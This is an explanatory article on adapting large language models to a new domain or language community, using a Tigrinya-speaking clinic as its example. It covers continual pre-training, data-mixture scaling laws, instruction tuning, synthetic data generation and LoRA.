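# Continual pre-training, instruction tuning and RLHF as ways to adapt a language model to a new domain or user group

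## Ways of adapting a language model, and what each one trains on

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it on a large collection of writing, much of it from the web, and then train it again to answer questions and carry out requests. The resulting model suits the general public, but a hospital, a law firm or a community whose language has little text online may need a more specialized one. Few of them can pay for a new model, so they adapt an existing one. Usually that means more training, which changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes.

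Most work on adapting language models uses three methods. Continual pre-training trains the model further on raw text, such as medical journals or newspapers in another language. Instruction tuning trains it on requests paired with good answers. Preference optimisation trains it to give answers that judges prefer, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Suppose a clinic wants an assistant for patients who speak Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia with far less text online than English. An off-the-shelf model may lack facts, such as which vaccines the national schedule includes or what a common local medicine contains. It may lack fluency, misreading questions or writing broken Tigrinya even though its advice in English is sound. It may answer in the wrong form, for example with an essay when a nurse would ask how old the child is. It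 may also lack judgement about what these particular patients need. Advice to call one's insurer, or to take a tablet with breakfast during a religious fast, can be accurate, fluent and well laid out but still useless to the patient.

These failures can look alike in the model's output. A wrong dose may come from a missing fact or a misread question, and the clinic would need different training data to fix each.

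### Base models and the order of training

Language models work on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. A base model has only learned to predict the next token, so it tends to continue documents rather than answer questions. Developers train an instruction-tuned model to answer requests, usually with some safety training included. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares the two types using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the numbering of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model, also names Bush but stops after two sentences about his terms in office.

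*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows the same gap in French. The researchers asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main base model, in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. It returned three more writing assignments instead of a story. InstructGPT, their instruction-tuned version, wrote the story. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate the difference, but did not select the outputs. More than 96% of the tuning data was in English, so instruction-following had carried over to a language with very little tuning data. It carried over only partly, because InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages, which would be a serious fault for the clinic.

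Developers build an instruction-tuned model in stages. Pre-training produces the base model, then come instruction tuning and preference optimisation. The later stages, which shape how the model answers, are together called post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a recent version of the full sequence for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pre-training covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage adds 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a further 50 to 100 billion accustom the model to long documents. Post-training then consists of instruction tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. For the model with 32 billion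 parameters, or weights, the stages up to the base model took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

These stages can overlap. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into midtraining, so their base model has already trained on requests with answers before instruction tuning starts. When an experiment begins from a recent base model, some of the improvement credited to a later stage may therefore come from an earlier one. The later stages have also become more elaborate. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which developers train nine, ten or more specialist models and then train one final model to reproduce the specialists' abilities.

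*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, questions the usual practice of training on a specialist field only after pre-training. The team took about 300 million tokens from each of three fields (chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs) and mixed them into pre-training as up to 5% of the tokens, repeating the text as needed to reach that share. They then trained each model on its field's text alone and compared it with a model trained on the field only in that last step. Early exposure lowered the final prediction error on unseen text from the field by between 0.8% and 2.0%, and the models also lost less of their general knowledge. On the proofs, the improvement was enough for a model of 1 billion parameters to beat one of 3 billion. The clinic can do little with this finding, because whoever pre-trains the model chooses the data.

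### What goes in, and what signal the model gets

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models keep learning after release, divides the field into continual pre-training, continual fine-tuning and continual alignment, which correspond to the stages of a developer's original training. Adapting a model in effect means repeating one of these stages with different data.

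Continual pre-training uses plain text, which nobody has to label because the correct prediction at each position is the next token in the text. For the clinic, this might be Tigrinya news, health leaflets and whatever medical writing exists in the language. The model gets a signal at every token about what this kind of writing looks like, but no signal about whether a reply would help a patient.

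Instruction tuning uses the same token-by-token prediction on much more selective material, such as a patient's question followed by a good nurse's reply. As Lambert points out, the model learns to imitate a specific response. The data doesn't include information about how much worse another response would have been.

Preference optimisation trains a model on people's choices between two or more answers to the same question. From these choices the model learns about each answer as a whole, including which kinds of answer to avoid. In RLHF, a second model, the reward model, first learns to predict the judges' choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The judges don't need to be able to write the ideal answer themselves. A Tigrinya-speaking grandmother may not be able to draft a leaflet on diabetes, but she can probably say which of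 two explanations she would follow.

### Knowledge first, manner later?

A simple way to match the methods to the clinic's problems is to use text for facts and fluency, examples for form, and judgements for what patients need. This assumes a common summary of how language models work, in which a model's knowledge comes from pre-training and its way of responding comes from post-training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that post-training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. Part of the reasoning was that post-training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pre-training, which left little room to teach the model anything new.

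*LIMA* (2023) named the idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. A small set of examples should then be enough, and the project assembled just 1,000, with varied questions and answers in a uniform style. If the hypothesis is right, a few hundred careful Tigrinya replies might be all the further training the clinic needs for a base model that already has the language and the medical knowledge, but they would do very little for one that has neither.

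Some of the best evidence in favour comes from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, who noticed that its supporters had been measuring different things. Some counted training examples, others counted changed weights, and others showed that a clever prompt could do the work alone. The paper converts all of these into one quantity. The complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance when it can use the model:

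C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here P is a program, and its length includes any training data, added weights or prompt it carries. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it. On mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, the team found that programs of about 151 kilobytes, the size of one photograph, could bring some models to strong performance on some of the tasks. They also found that strong performance first became possible after pre-training, but reaching it in full could take a program of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level.

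This supports the summary for abilities the model already had. The measure leaves out the effort of finding the short program, so the 151-kilobyte figure doesn't show how much work adaptation takes. Pre-training had prepared the models well for all three tasks, so the results don't show what happens with a language that barely appeared in the pre-training data.

Critics have mostly objected to the choice of tests. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that LIMA and its successors mainly tested chat, where a change of style can improve results a lot, and asks whether post-training can also add knowledge from after the pre-training cutoff. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the superficial part of what post-training adds and gives only that part to a base model. That part accounts for much of the gain, particularly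 in safety and in avoiding toxic language, but not all of it.

Lambert goes further and calls the hypothesis wrong. Reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can lead a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of format. The argument that post-training uses only a small share of the computing has weakened as well. By his figures, post-training took about 5% of the computing for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and the share has been rising since. He still thinks post-training draws out potential that the base model already contains, but expects this to hold mainly for the light training people use to specialise a model, as in the clinic's case. So the common summary may well be wrong for the largest developers but roughly true for people adapting their models. It remains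 a hypothesis, and experiments on smaller languages, professional knowledge and values test different parts of it.

### Domains, user groups and two early experiments

Adapting a language model to a subject is a different task from adapting it to a group of people, and the two papers that did most to establish current methods each addressed a different one.

In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) started from RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in hidden words and used for classifying texts, not for conversation. They adapted it to domains, which they define as bodies of language with a common topic or genre, such as science or mystery novels. They trained it further on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or Amazon reviews, using 2 to 8 billion tokens of each, and then tested it on two classification tasks per domain. Scores rose on seven of the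 eight tasks and stayed at 93.9 on the eighth, sorting news by topic. The gains were most consistent where the new text differed from what RoBERTa had already seen. The score for classifying why computer scientists cite one another rose from 63.0 to 75.4, although that test had only 139 items and results varied by several points between runs.

The team also trained the model on the wrong domain as a control, and in most cases it did worse than with no extra training. For example, its score on detecting partisan news was 86.6 without extra training and 76.4 after training on computer science papers. The benefit therefore came from training on relevant text, not just on more text.

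A user group is a set of people with their own language, needs and values, and its members may ask about anything. The clinic has to deal with both a domain and a user group. Cardiology is a domain, and a model trained on a large collection of cardiology papers would learn how specialists write to each other but little about how a frightened patient wants to hear a diagnosis. Language has features of both, because it shows up in text much as a domain does, while its speakers may also differ in what they consider a good answer.

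Ouyang and colleagues adapted GPT-3 to a group of people in three steps that became the standard method. Contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for instruction tuning. For 33,000 prompts, they then ranked four to nine of the model's outputs at a time, and the team trained a reward model on these rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model by reinforcement learning on 31,000 more prompts, using the reward model to score its outputs. Judges preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

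The preferences used to train InstructGPT came from about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons. Other contractors who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much, but they came from the same staffing firms, so their ratings are weak evidence of what Tigrinya-speaking patients would prefer. OpenAI acknowledged a bias towards the cultural values of English-speaking people and argued that when a text particularly affects a minority group, that group's preferences should count for more.

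### Leaving the weights alone

The clinic can often partly adapt the model without any training. Prompting adds instructions, and perhaps a few sample answers, to the text the model receives with each question. Retrieval searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds those. Meta's *Methods for adapting large language models* (2024), a guide for small product teams, advises starting with simple methods like these and adding complexity only as needed. It warns that both make each query longer and so more expensive to run.

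How much a prompt can improve a model's output depends on the model and the task. Ouyang and colleagues found that adding carefully chosen examples to GPT-3's prompt closed part of the gap between it and the largest InstructGPT model, which won 85% of comparisons against GPT-3 without the examples and 71% with them.

Retrieval suits facts that change. A nurse can update a vaccination schedule in a file, and the model never has to memorise it. But the model still has to interpret the patient's question and write a reply the patient can follow. A prompt can include a glossary and some sample answers, but if the model handles the patient's language very poorly, the clinic will probably need to train it on a large amount of text in that language.

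## Continual pre-training on text from the domain

Training on Tigrinya text adjusts the model's weights so that, at each position, the token that actually came next becomes more probable. The quantity it lowers is the next-token loss, which Chen and colleagues write as

L = −(1/T) Σ_t log P(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1})

T is the number of tokens in the text, w_t is the token at position t, and P is the probability the model assigned to that token given the tokens before it. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Because the loss covers every position, the model gets about 800 corrections from an 800-token leaflet, but only one from a judge's choice between two replies.

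But the average loss gives every token equal weight. Most of a medical leaflet is ordinary language, and only a few tokens are doses or drug names, so the loss can fall a long way before the model has learned the facts the clinic needs.

Researchers track progress with the validation loss, the average loss per token on text kept out of training. They often report it as perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 3 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens.

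### Collecting text, checking the tokenizer, choosing a model

Preparing the text can take a lot of work. In *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, Vreš, Arčon and colleagues (2026) adapted the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to Slovene. They estimated that about 40 billion tokens of authentic Slovene text were available, roughly a thousandth of what Meta used for Llama 4. They gathered news, laws, university theses, medical books and web pages, and redid the text recognition on scans from the national library because the old transcriptions were poor. They also machine-translated the English Wikipedia into Slovene.

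Raw text collections need cleaning before training. *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (Faroz, 2025) describes a simple procedure that drops very short or repetitive documents, removes duplicates, and packs the remaining text into sequences of equal length to avoid wasting computation on padding. Removing duplicates matters because a page that appears fifty times counts fifty times in the loss.

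The Slovene team also planned the order of the text. The first 13 billion tokens paired English documents with their Slovene translations, to ease the model from one language into the other. The next 101 billion were about half Slovene, 28% English and 22% Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, which are close enough to Slovene to help the model learn it. The team saved its best text, including the newest articles and theses, for a final 20 billion tokens. For the clinic, Amharic text might help the model learn Tigrinya in the same way, since the two languages are related and use the same script.

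Before training, the clinic should check how the model's tokenizer splits Tigrinya. A tokenizer cuts text into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary that usually reflects the most common languages in the developer's data. A common English word tends to be one token, while a Tigrinya word may break into many. Counting the tokens per word in a sample of text is enough to detect this. With heavy splitting, each sentence takes more computation to process, and fewer words fit in the model's input.

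Extending the vocabulary gives frequent words their own tokens, but each new token needs an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. If the embedding starts as random numbers, the model loses what it had learned about the word as a series of fragments. Vreš and colleagues report that two early Chinese versions of Llama lost knowledge because their developers added tokens without deriving the new embeddings from existing ones (embedding transfer). Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, left Llama 2's vocabulary unchanged for Basque, Arabic and Indonesian because it already covered their scripts. Extending the vocabulary is probably worth the risk only when words are split into many fragments and there is enough text to train the new embeddings.

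The choice of starting model can matter more than any of this. On the Basque exams that Elhady and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 42.3% before any adaptation, while the older Llama 2 with 13 billion reached about the same score, 42.5%, only after training on 4.7 billion tokens of Basque. So the clinic should first test several current models on Tigrinya. Vreš and colleagues picked Gemma 3 partly because its largest version beat other multilingual models on Slovene tests, and they passed over models such as DeepSeek that are often too big for an institution to run on its own machines.

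### Raising the learning rate and lowering it again

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Developers lower it towards the end of pre-training to reduce the loss, so a released model has usually finished training at a very small rate. Further training at that rate would teach it little. Developers usually solve this by re-warming, which means raising the rate again over the first steps and then lowering it a second time. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) combined re-warming with replay, which mixes general or earlier training text into the new text. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters learned new text this way with almost no loss of performance on the old text.

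A higher learning rate speeds up learning but can make training unstable or damage general abilities. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that too high a rate hurt general abilities even with replay. In *Thomson* (2026), a project to adapt large models for national use, the developers ran short pilots at each model size. Training was unstable at the highest rates and the model learned too slowly at the lowest, so they chose the intermediate rate with the lowest stable loss.

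Some of the difficulty comes from the starting model. In *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) compared base models whose developers had lowered the learning rate to different degrees. Models that had kept a higher rate ended with a lower loss on the new domain, with or without re-warming. The team therefore asks developers to also release a version from before the final decay. The clinic can't make such a version, but it can look for one that a developer has released.

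### How much general text to keep

Training only on domain text lowers loss on that text fastest, but loss on general text tends to rise. Adding general text slows both changes. In 2024, two groups published formulas for choosing the mixture.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, call the share of domain text R and set two conditions for the end of training, after T_max tokens:

L_gen(R, T_max) ≤ L_gen(before) + ε

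L_dom(R, T_max) < L_dom(before)

The tolerance ε is the rise in general loss that the developer will accept, and the team set it at 0.05. General loss usually rises at first and then falls, and the team's third condition is that it must have levelled off or started to fall before the tokens run out. The critical mixture ratio is the largest R that meets all three conditions.

To measure the critical ratio, the team pre-trained four small models on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, English and code, then trained each on another 20 billion tokens with different shares of financial text. The ratio rose with model size, from 29.8% at 460 million parameters to 47.8% at 3.1 billion. It also depended on the domain. For the smallest model, it was 36.7% with academic papers, which made up about a tenth of the original data, a larger share than finance.

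The ratio also depends on how long training lasts. For the smallest model on financial text, the fitted curve is roughly

R = 0.225 · T^0.269 − 0.481

with T in units of 200 million tokens. At 20 billion tokens this gives about 30%. At 10 billion it gives about 16%, because a shorter run leaves less time for the general loss to come back down.

Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, fitted a formula for the loss itself, using Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and six domains:

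L(N, D, r) = E + A/N^α + B·r^η/D^β + C/(r + ε)^γ

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and r the share of the kind of text whose loss the formula predicts. The other letters are constants that the team estimated from small runs, and ε only keeps the last term finite when r is zero. The team fits the formula twice, once for domain loss and once for general loss, then looks for the share of domain text that minimizes domain loss while keeping general loss within a limit.

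In one of their cases, a developer wants to train a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of chemistry and general text, and will accept a 3% rise in general loss. General loss starts at 2.8602, so the limit is 2.8602 × 1.03 = 2.9460. The formula gives 92.4% as the best share of chemistry, which is 9.24 billion tokens, with 0.76 billion of general text. It predicts a general loss of 2.9458 and a domain loss of 1.7284. When the team trained the model, the losses were 2.9445 and 1.7291.

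The 92% share is so much higher than 30% or 48% because the two groups set different conditions. In Gu and colleagues' runs, general loss rose by less than 0.02 even with 75% financial text, well within their tolerance, but they also required it to start falling again before the end of training, and that requirement limited the share. Que and colleagues accepted a rise of 0.086 and had no such requirement. The clinic has to decide how much damage is acceptable before it can use the formulas to choose a mixture.

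The clinic will also probably run out of Tigrinya text before it runs out of computing time. Que and colleagues tested a similar case with a fixed 5 billion tokens of written music and unlimited general text. The formula gave 73.2% as the best share of music, and that share had the lowest domain loss of the ten they tried. But the losses between 20% and 80% music differed by only about 2.5%, so a rough guess would have worked nearly as well.

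Later work extends the formulas to scarce data and to the course of training. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) gives a law that predicts both the best share of a small dataset and how often to repeat it, and tests it on cases such as 1 billion tokens of German. *Perplexity-Aware Data Scaling Law* (2025) brings in how predictable the new text already is to the model. Wang and colleagues predict the loss at every step of training:

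L(t) = L_base(t) + B · (1 − (1 + E·S)^−β)

L_base(t) is the loss the model would have reached if it had kept training on its original kind of text. The second part is the effect of switching to new text, which raises the loss on general text and lowers it on domain text. S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, so a high rate for a short time can shift the model as far as a low rate for a long time. Replay makes the shift smaller. B, E and β are fitted constants.

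Wang and colleagues also find that general loss may never return to its starting value if the base model was already well trained or the new text is very different. More training then often makes the model worse at everything outside the domain. This casts doubt on Gu and colleagues' suggestion that almost any share of domain text would become acceptable with unlimited tokens, because general loss would always start falling again eventually. Both groups used small models, but today's base models have trained on trillions of tokens and are more likely to behave as Wang and colleagues describe.

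Many developers still choose a round number for the share of replay and then check how well it works. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* used 20% replay, and scores on every group of general tests stayed within 1.2 points of the starting model's over 65 billion tokens of training. Raising replay to 40% brought no clear benefit. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method that chooses the replay during training instead of fixing the share in advance.

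### Deciding when to stop

If a schedule lowers the learning rate along a fixed curve, the developer has to choose the length of training in advance. In many recent projects, developers hold the rate constant after the warm-up and lower it only once they decide to finish. In *Replay on Demand*, the rate starts to fall when the validation loss on the domain has stopped improving in a comparison run without replay. *Thomson* lowers the rate over the last 20% of the tokens.

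The latest saved copy of the model isn't always the best one from which to start lowering the learning rate. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) reports that with limited training data, scores on the search task tended to fall late in the phase when the rate was held constant. The developers tested several saved copies on the real tasks and lowered the rate from the best one. The clinic could do the same with a few hundred questions from its own patients, as long as it keeps them out of the training text.

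### Low loss but weak answers in Basque, Arabic and Indonesian

Elhady and colleagues found that loss, which the mixture formulas use to evaluate a model, can miss most of what matters when the model is trained on a new language. They started from Llama 2, whose original data was 0.03% Indonesian and less than 0.005% Basque or Arabic, and trained it on 4.5 to 4.7 billion tokens of each language. They trained one version on only the new language and the other on a mixture with 20% English. They tested both on multiple-choice exams written in each language, and repeated the Basque experiment with newer models.

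| Model and language | Perplexity with / without English | Exam score before | After, with English | After, without English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 3.35 / 3.58 | 27.4% | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 2.82 / 2.79 | 29.5% | 42.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 1.73 / 1.82 | 42.3% | 55.8% | 54.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 1.52 / 1.48 | 42.2% | 49.4% | 46.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 2.09 / 2.12 | 32.5% | 34.3% | 32.7% |
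| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 3.25 / 3.05 | 26.7% | 30.8% | 26.9% |

The versions trained with and without English had nearly the same perplexity on unseen text in the new language, and each had the lower perplexity in three of the six pairs. On the exams, the version trained with English scored higher every time. Without English, the smaller Llama 2 scored 28.9% in Basque, not far above the 25.6% expected from guessing.

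The explanation is that the exams depend on in-context learning. The model sees a few solved questions before the real one and has to infer from them what kind of answer to give, a skill that isn't specific to any one language. The team measured this skill with Copain, a test made of patterns such as three numbers followed by the largest of them, with no written instructions. The smaller Llama 2 scored 44.7% before continual pre-training. When it was trained only on Basque, its score fell almost to zero within the first few steps and recovered only to 20.1%. With English in the mixture, it ended at 43.4%. Perplexity didn't measure this skill because it was calculated on validation text from the same collection as the training text.

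The weights of the Basque-only version also changed sharply early in training. After 100 steps, they had moved seven times as far from the original model's weights as those of the mixed version. They moved further in the first ten steps than the mixed version's weights did in the whole run.

If the damage happens early, training should need English only at the start. In the team's tests, models that saw English during just the first 10% of steps did about as well as those that saw it throughout. Models trained without any English also did about as well, on the whole, when the team repeatedly averaged their weights with earlier values, which limited how far the weights drifted. A learning rate ten times lower didn't solve the problem, and it made the model learn less Basque.

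LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals fixed, preserved most of the model's in-context learning ability, with 39.6% on Copain, but scored only 28.0% on the exam. In Arabic, weight averaging scored ten points higher on Copain than mixing in English did, and one point lower on the exam. In-context learning therefore explains a good part of the gap, but the model also has to change enough to learn the language.

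English helped least with Llama 3.1, which was already fairly good at Basque. This fits the team's view that English softens an abrupt change, since the change is smaller for a model that knows some of the language. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) summarises related work by Kotha and Liang, which also found that replay can help a model learn more from the new text. How much it helps depends on how much of that text was in the model's pre-training. The Basque study covers only multiple-choice exams and one set of mathematics problems, where the smaller Llama 2 scored 9.6% with English and 1.9% without. Still, including some English in the mixture has little downside for the clinic, which should test the result on questions as well as on loss.

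### Facts that appear only once

Suppose the clinic has 200 treatment guides and each states a given fact once. Training on them unchanged will probably work poorly. Yang, Band and colleagues (*Synthetic continued pretraining*, 2024) note that a model needs to be trained on hundreds or thousands of different statements of a fact to learn it. One reason is the "reversal curse", where a model that has learned "A is B" often can't complete "B is". A sentence saying that a certain drug treats a certain infection may therefore not help when a patient names the infection and asks for the drug.

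The team tested this with 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all, and 4,609 multiple-choice questions about them. Llama 3 8B answered 39.5% correctly without the texts in its prompt. It did worse after training on the texts themselves, even though the team tuned the number of repetitions and the amount of replay. The team suggests that heavy training on such narrow text damaged the model's general English, and that the texts expressed each fact in too few ways.

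EntiGraph uses another language model to expand a small collection of documents into a larger one. The model first lists the people, places and ideas in a document. It then writes new passages about how pairs and groups of three of these relate, using the original document as context. GPT-4 Turbo produced 455 million tokens this way, about 350 times the original amount. After training on them, Llama 3 8B answered 56.2% of the questions correctly. Its score rose by a roughly constant number of points each time the amount of synthetic text doubled. Training on plain paraphrases improved the score much more slowly. GPT-4 itself scored only 51.3% without access to the books, so its prior knowledge of them can't fully explain the result.

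The new passages contain no facts beyond the originals, so it may seem odd that they help. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simple model. If one page links A to B and another links B to C, a model that only memorises will know both links but not the one from A to C. A generated passage can spell that link out. In their formula, accuracy after an amount t of synthetic text is roughly

Acc(t) ≈ p + C · (1 − Σ_k μ(k) · (1 − a_k)^t)

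where p is the share of links that the documents state directly and C depends on the share that a reader could work out by chaining them. Some links turn up in the generated text sooner than others, so the formula sorts them into groups: μ(k) is the size of group k, and a_k is how quickly its links appear. Accuracy eventually levels off, because no amount of rewriting can supply a fact that doesn't follow from the originals.

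Retrieval is a strong alternative for a collection this small. Llama 3 without the additional training scored 60.4% when a search system gave it relevant passages, more than the trained model scored without retrieval. Combining the trained model with retrieval gave 62.6%. The search system found the right article almost every time, which a clinic's may not. However, retrieval required no synthetic text or further training of the model. The clinic should probably set up retrieval first and consider training on synthetic text later.

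*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also covers EntiGraph but reports the same experiment, so it doesn't independently confirm the result. The broader practice of training on generated text has spread to the Slovene project, where Vreš and colleagues translated Wikipedia, had a larger Gemma model rewrite a million web pages, and translated mathematics texts to fill a gap in the Slovene data. They could do this because they already had a good Slovene translation model. If a generator writes broken Tigrinya, the clinic's model would learn to do the same, and a mistake about a dose could reappear in hundreds of passages.

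### Where the method fails

Repeating a small collection improves the model at first, but after enough repetitions the model gets worse on text it hasn't memorised. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* models this with two trends. With repetition, the loss on the training text keeps falling, while the gap between that loss and the loss on unseen text keeps growing. The model starts getting worse on unseen text when the gap grows faster than the training loss falls. Earlier formulas for repeated data accounted for the shrinking benefit of repetition but not for this later harm.

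Training can also fail to improve a model that is already good at the subject, even with plenty of text. In *ADEPT*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small recent base model, on large medical and mathematical collections. Its scores on three medical tests went from 48.4% to 48.5%, from 69.2% to 67.5% and from 63.7% to 62.8%. On school mathematics problems, its score fell from 57.6% to 51.9%, and adding replay brought it back only to 54.7%. By contrast, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) found gains with RoBERTa, which had seen far less specialist text.

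Prior knowledge is probably only part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues got better results from the same text by copying the layers that mattered least for general ability and training only the copies, with smaller updates to the more important parts of each copy. The mathematics score then rose to 70.5%, and the three medical scores rose by about two to three points. Evidently the model could still learn from the text, but with ordinary training it had lost more than it gained. The clinic should compare the adapted model with the original before assuming that more medical text has helped.

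Continual pre-training doesn't teach a base model to answer requests. Training on plain text can also weaken an instruction-tuned model's ability to answer them, which developers then have to restore. After continual pre-training on 140 billion tokens of text, Vreš and colleagues trained their model on more than 200,000 example answers in English and Slovene. They then entered it in a public arena where people compare answers in Slovene, and it won over 60% of its comparisons.

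## Instruction tuning on example answers

In the final stage of training, the Slovene developers tuned their model on more than 200,000 example answers. A clinic's nurses might write three hundred in a few afternoons, which could be enough to show a model how to reply to patients. But example answers are a poor way to teach a model medicine, and trying to do so can damage what it already knows. They can also change its values and which requests it refuses.

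### Writing, translating or generating the pairs

Of the 1,000 examples in *LIMA*, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for writing exercises. The developers wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection. They removed Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or in the first person, so that the rest sounded like a single assistant.

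The clinic is unlikely to find Tigrinya forums of that size. It could machine-translate English examples, but the results often sound unnatural. *InstructLR* (Keita, Diarra and colleagues, 2025) used a different method for three West African languages. For Zarma, a model first wrote 50,000 requests in French on 20 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to leave names and technical terms unchanged, then translated each request into Zarma and wrote the answer directly in Zarma. A second Gemini model checked the drafts against 3,000 clean sentences, 20 grammar rules and some glossaries. It passed 42,902 drafts, corrected 2,535, and flagged 4,563 that it couldn't fix. Native speakers then reviewed the corrected and flagged drafts.

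Llama 3.1 8B, trained on these pairs, scored 22.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference answer. A version trained on machine translations of the same French requests scored 13.5. The reference answers came from the same pipeline as the training pairs, which favours the first model, but native speakers also preferred its answers in 78.4% of comparisons. The method only works if some model can already write passable text in the language. The reviewers checked about one draft in seven, and only for fluency, grammar and spelling, so a clinic would also need a nurse to check the medical content.

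### Training on the answer only

Before training, the developer puts each pair into a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the standing instructions, the user's request and the assistant's answer begin. Another marker closes the answer, and the model learns from it when to stop writing.

The loss is the next-token loss again, except that the sum covers only the answer. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mix-CPT*, write it as

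L = −Σ_j log P(r_j | q, r_1, …, r_{j−1})

where q is the request with its markers and r_j is the token at position j of the answer. The model still reads the request, which affects every prediction, but training doesn't correct it for failing to guess what the patient would ask.

Suppose a mother writes "My daughter has a fever" and the nurse's example answer is "How old is she?" With invented but plausible probabilities, and treating each word as one token, the loss looks like this:

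| Token | Probability before training | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| My daughter has a fever | not used | none |
| How | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| old | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| she | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| ? | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| end-of-answer marker | 0.10 | 2.30 |

Almost three quarters of the loss comes from "How", which begins a question instead of an essay, and the end marker, which ends the response. The model could already finish the question once it had started it. This may be part of why so few examples can change a model's manner.

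The developer also has to decide how many times to go through the examples. *LIMA* went through its examples up to 15 times and picked the best saved copy by reading answers to 50 test prompts, because perplexity didn't track the quality of the answers. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied four datasets from customers of the company Baseten and recommend far fewer passes. After about two, the validation loss got worse, the quality of the answers didn't improve, and the models became worse at following general instructions. In their data, validation loss did predict quality when they compared runs of the same model on the same dataset with the same method, but not when they compared different model families. The clinic could use validation loss to choose between two such runs, but should have nurses read the answers before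 choosing between two models.

### What LoRA saves

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. For an input a, the layer's output becomes

h = W₀a + (α/r) · BAa

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α sets how strongly they affect the output. As *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, a matrix with n_in inputs and n_out outputs has n_in × n_out weights, while its LoRA addition has r(n_in + n_out). If both dimensions are 4,096 and the rank is 8, LoRA trains 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million.

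LoRA mainly saves memory. A common optimiser stores the gradient of each trained weight and running averages of the gradient and its square, but with LoRA it needs these only for the small matrices. For GPT-3, *LoRA* (2021), the original paper, reports using a third of the GPU memory needed for full fine-tuning and training up to 10,000 times fewer weights. After training, a developer can add BA to W₀, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

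LoRA skips the gradients of the frozen weights, which removes about a third of the work per token. It can need more training steps than full fine-tuning, though, which offsets some of that saving. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), a small Qwen3 model needed 1.56 times as many steps with LoRA at rank 8 and 1.13 times as many at rank 64. The total computation was 0.95 times that of full fine-tuning at rank 8 and 0.85 times at rank 64, based on a single run of each.

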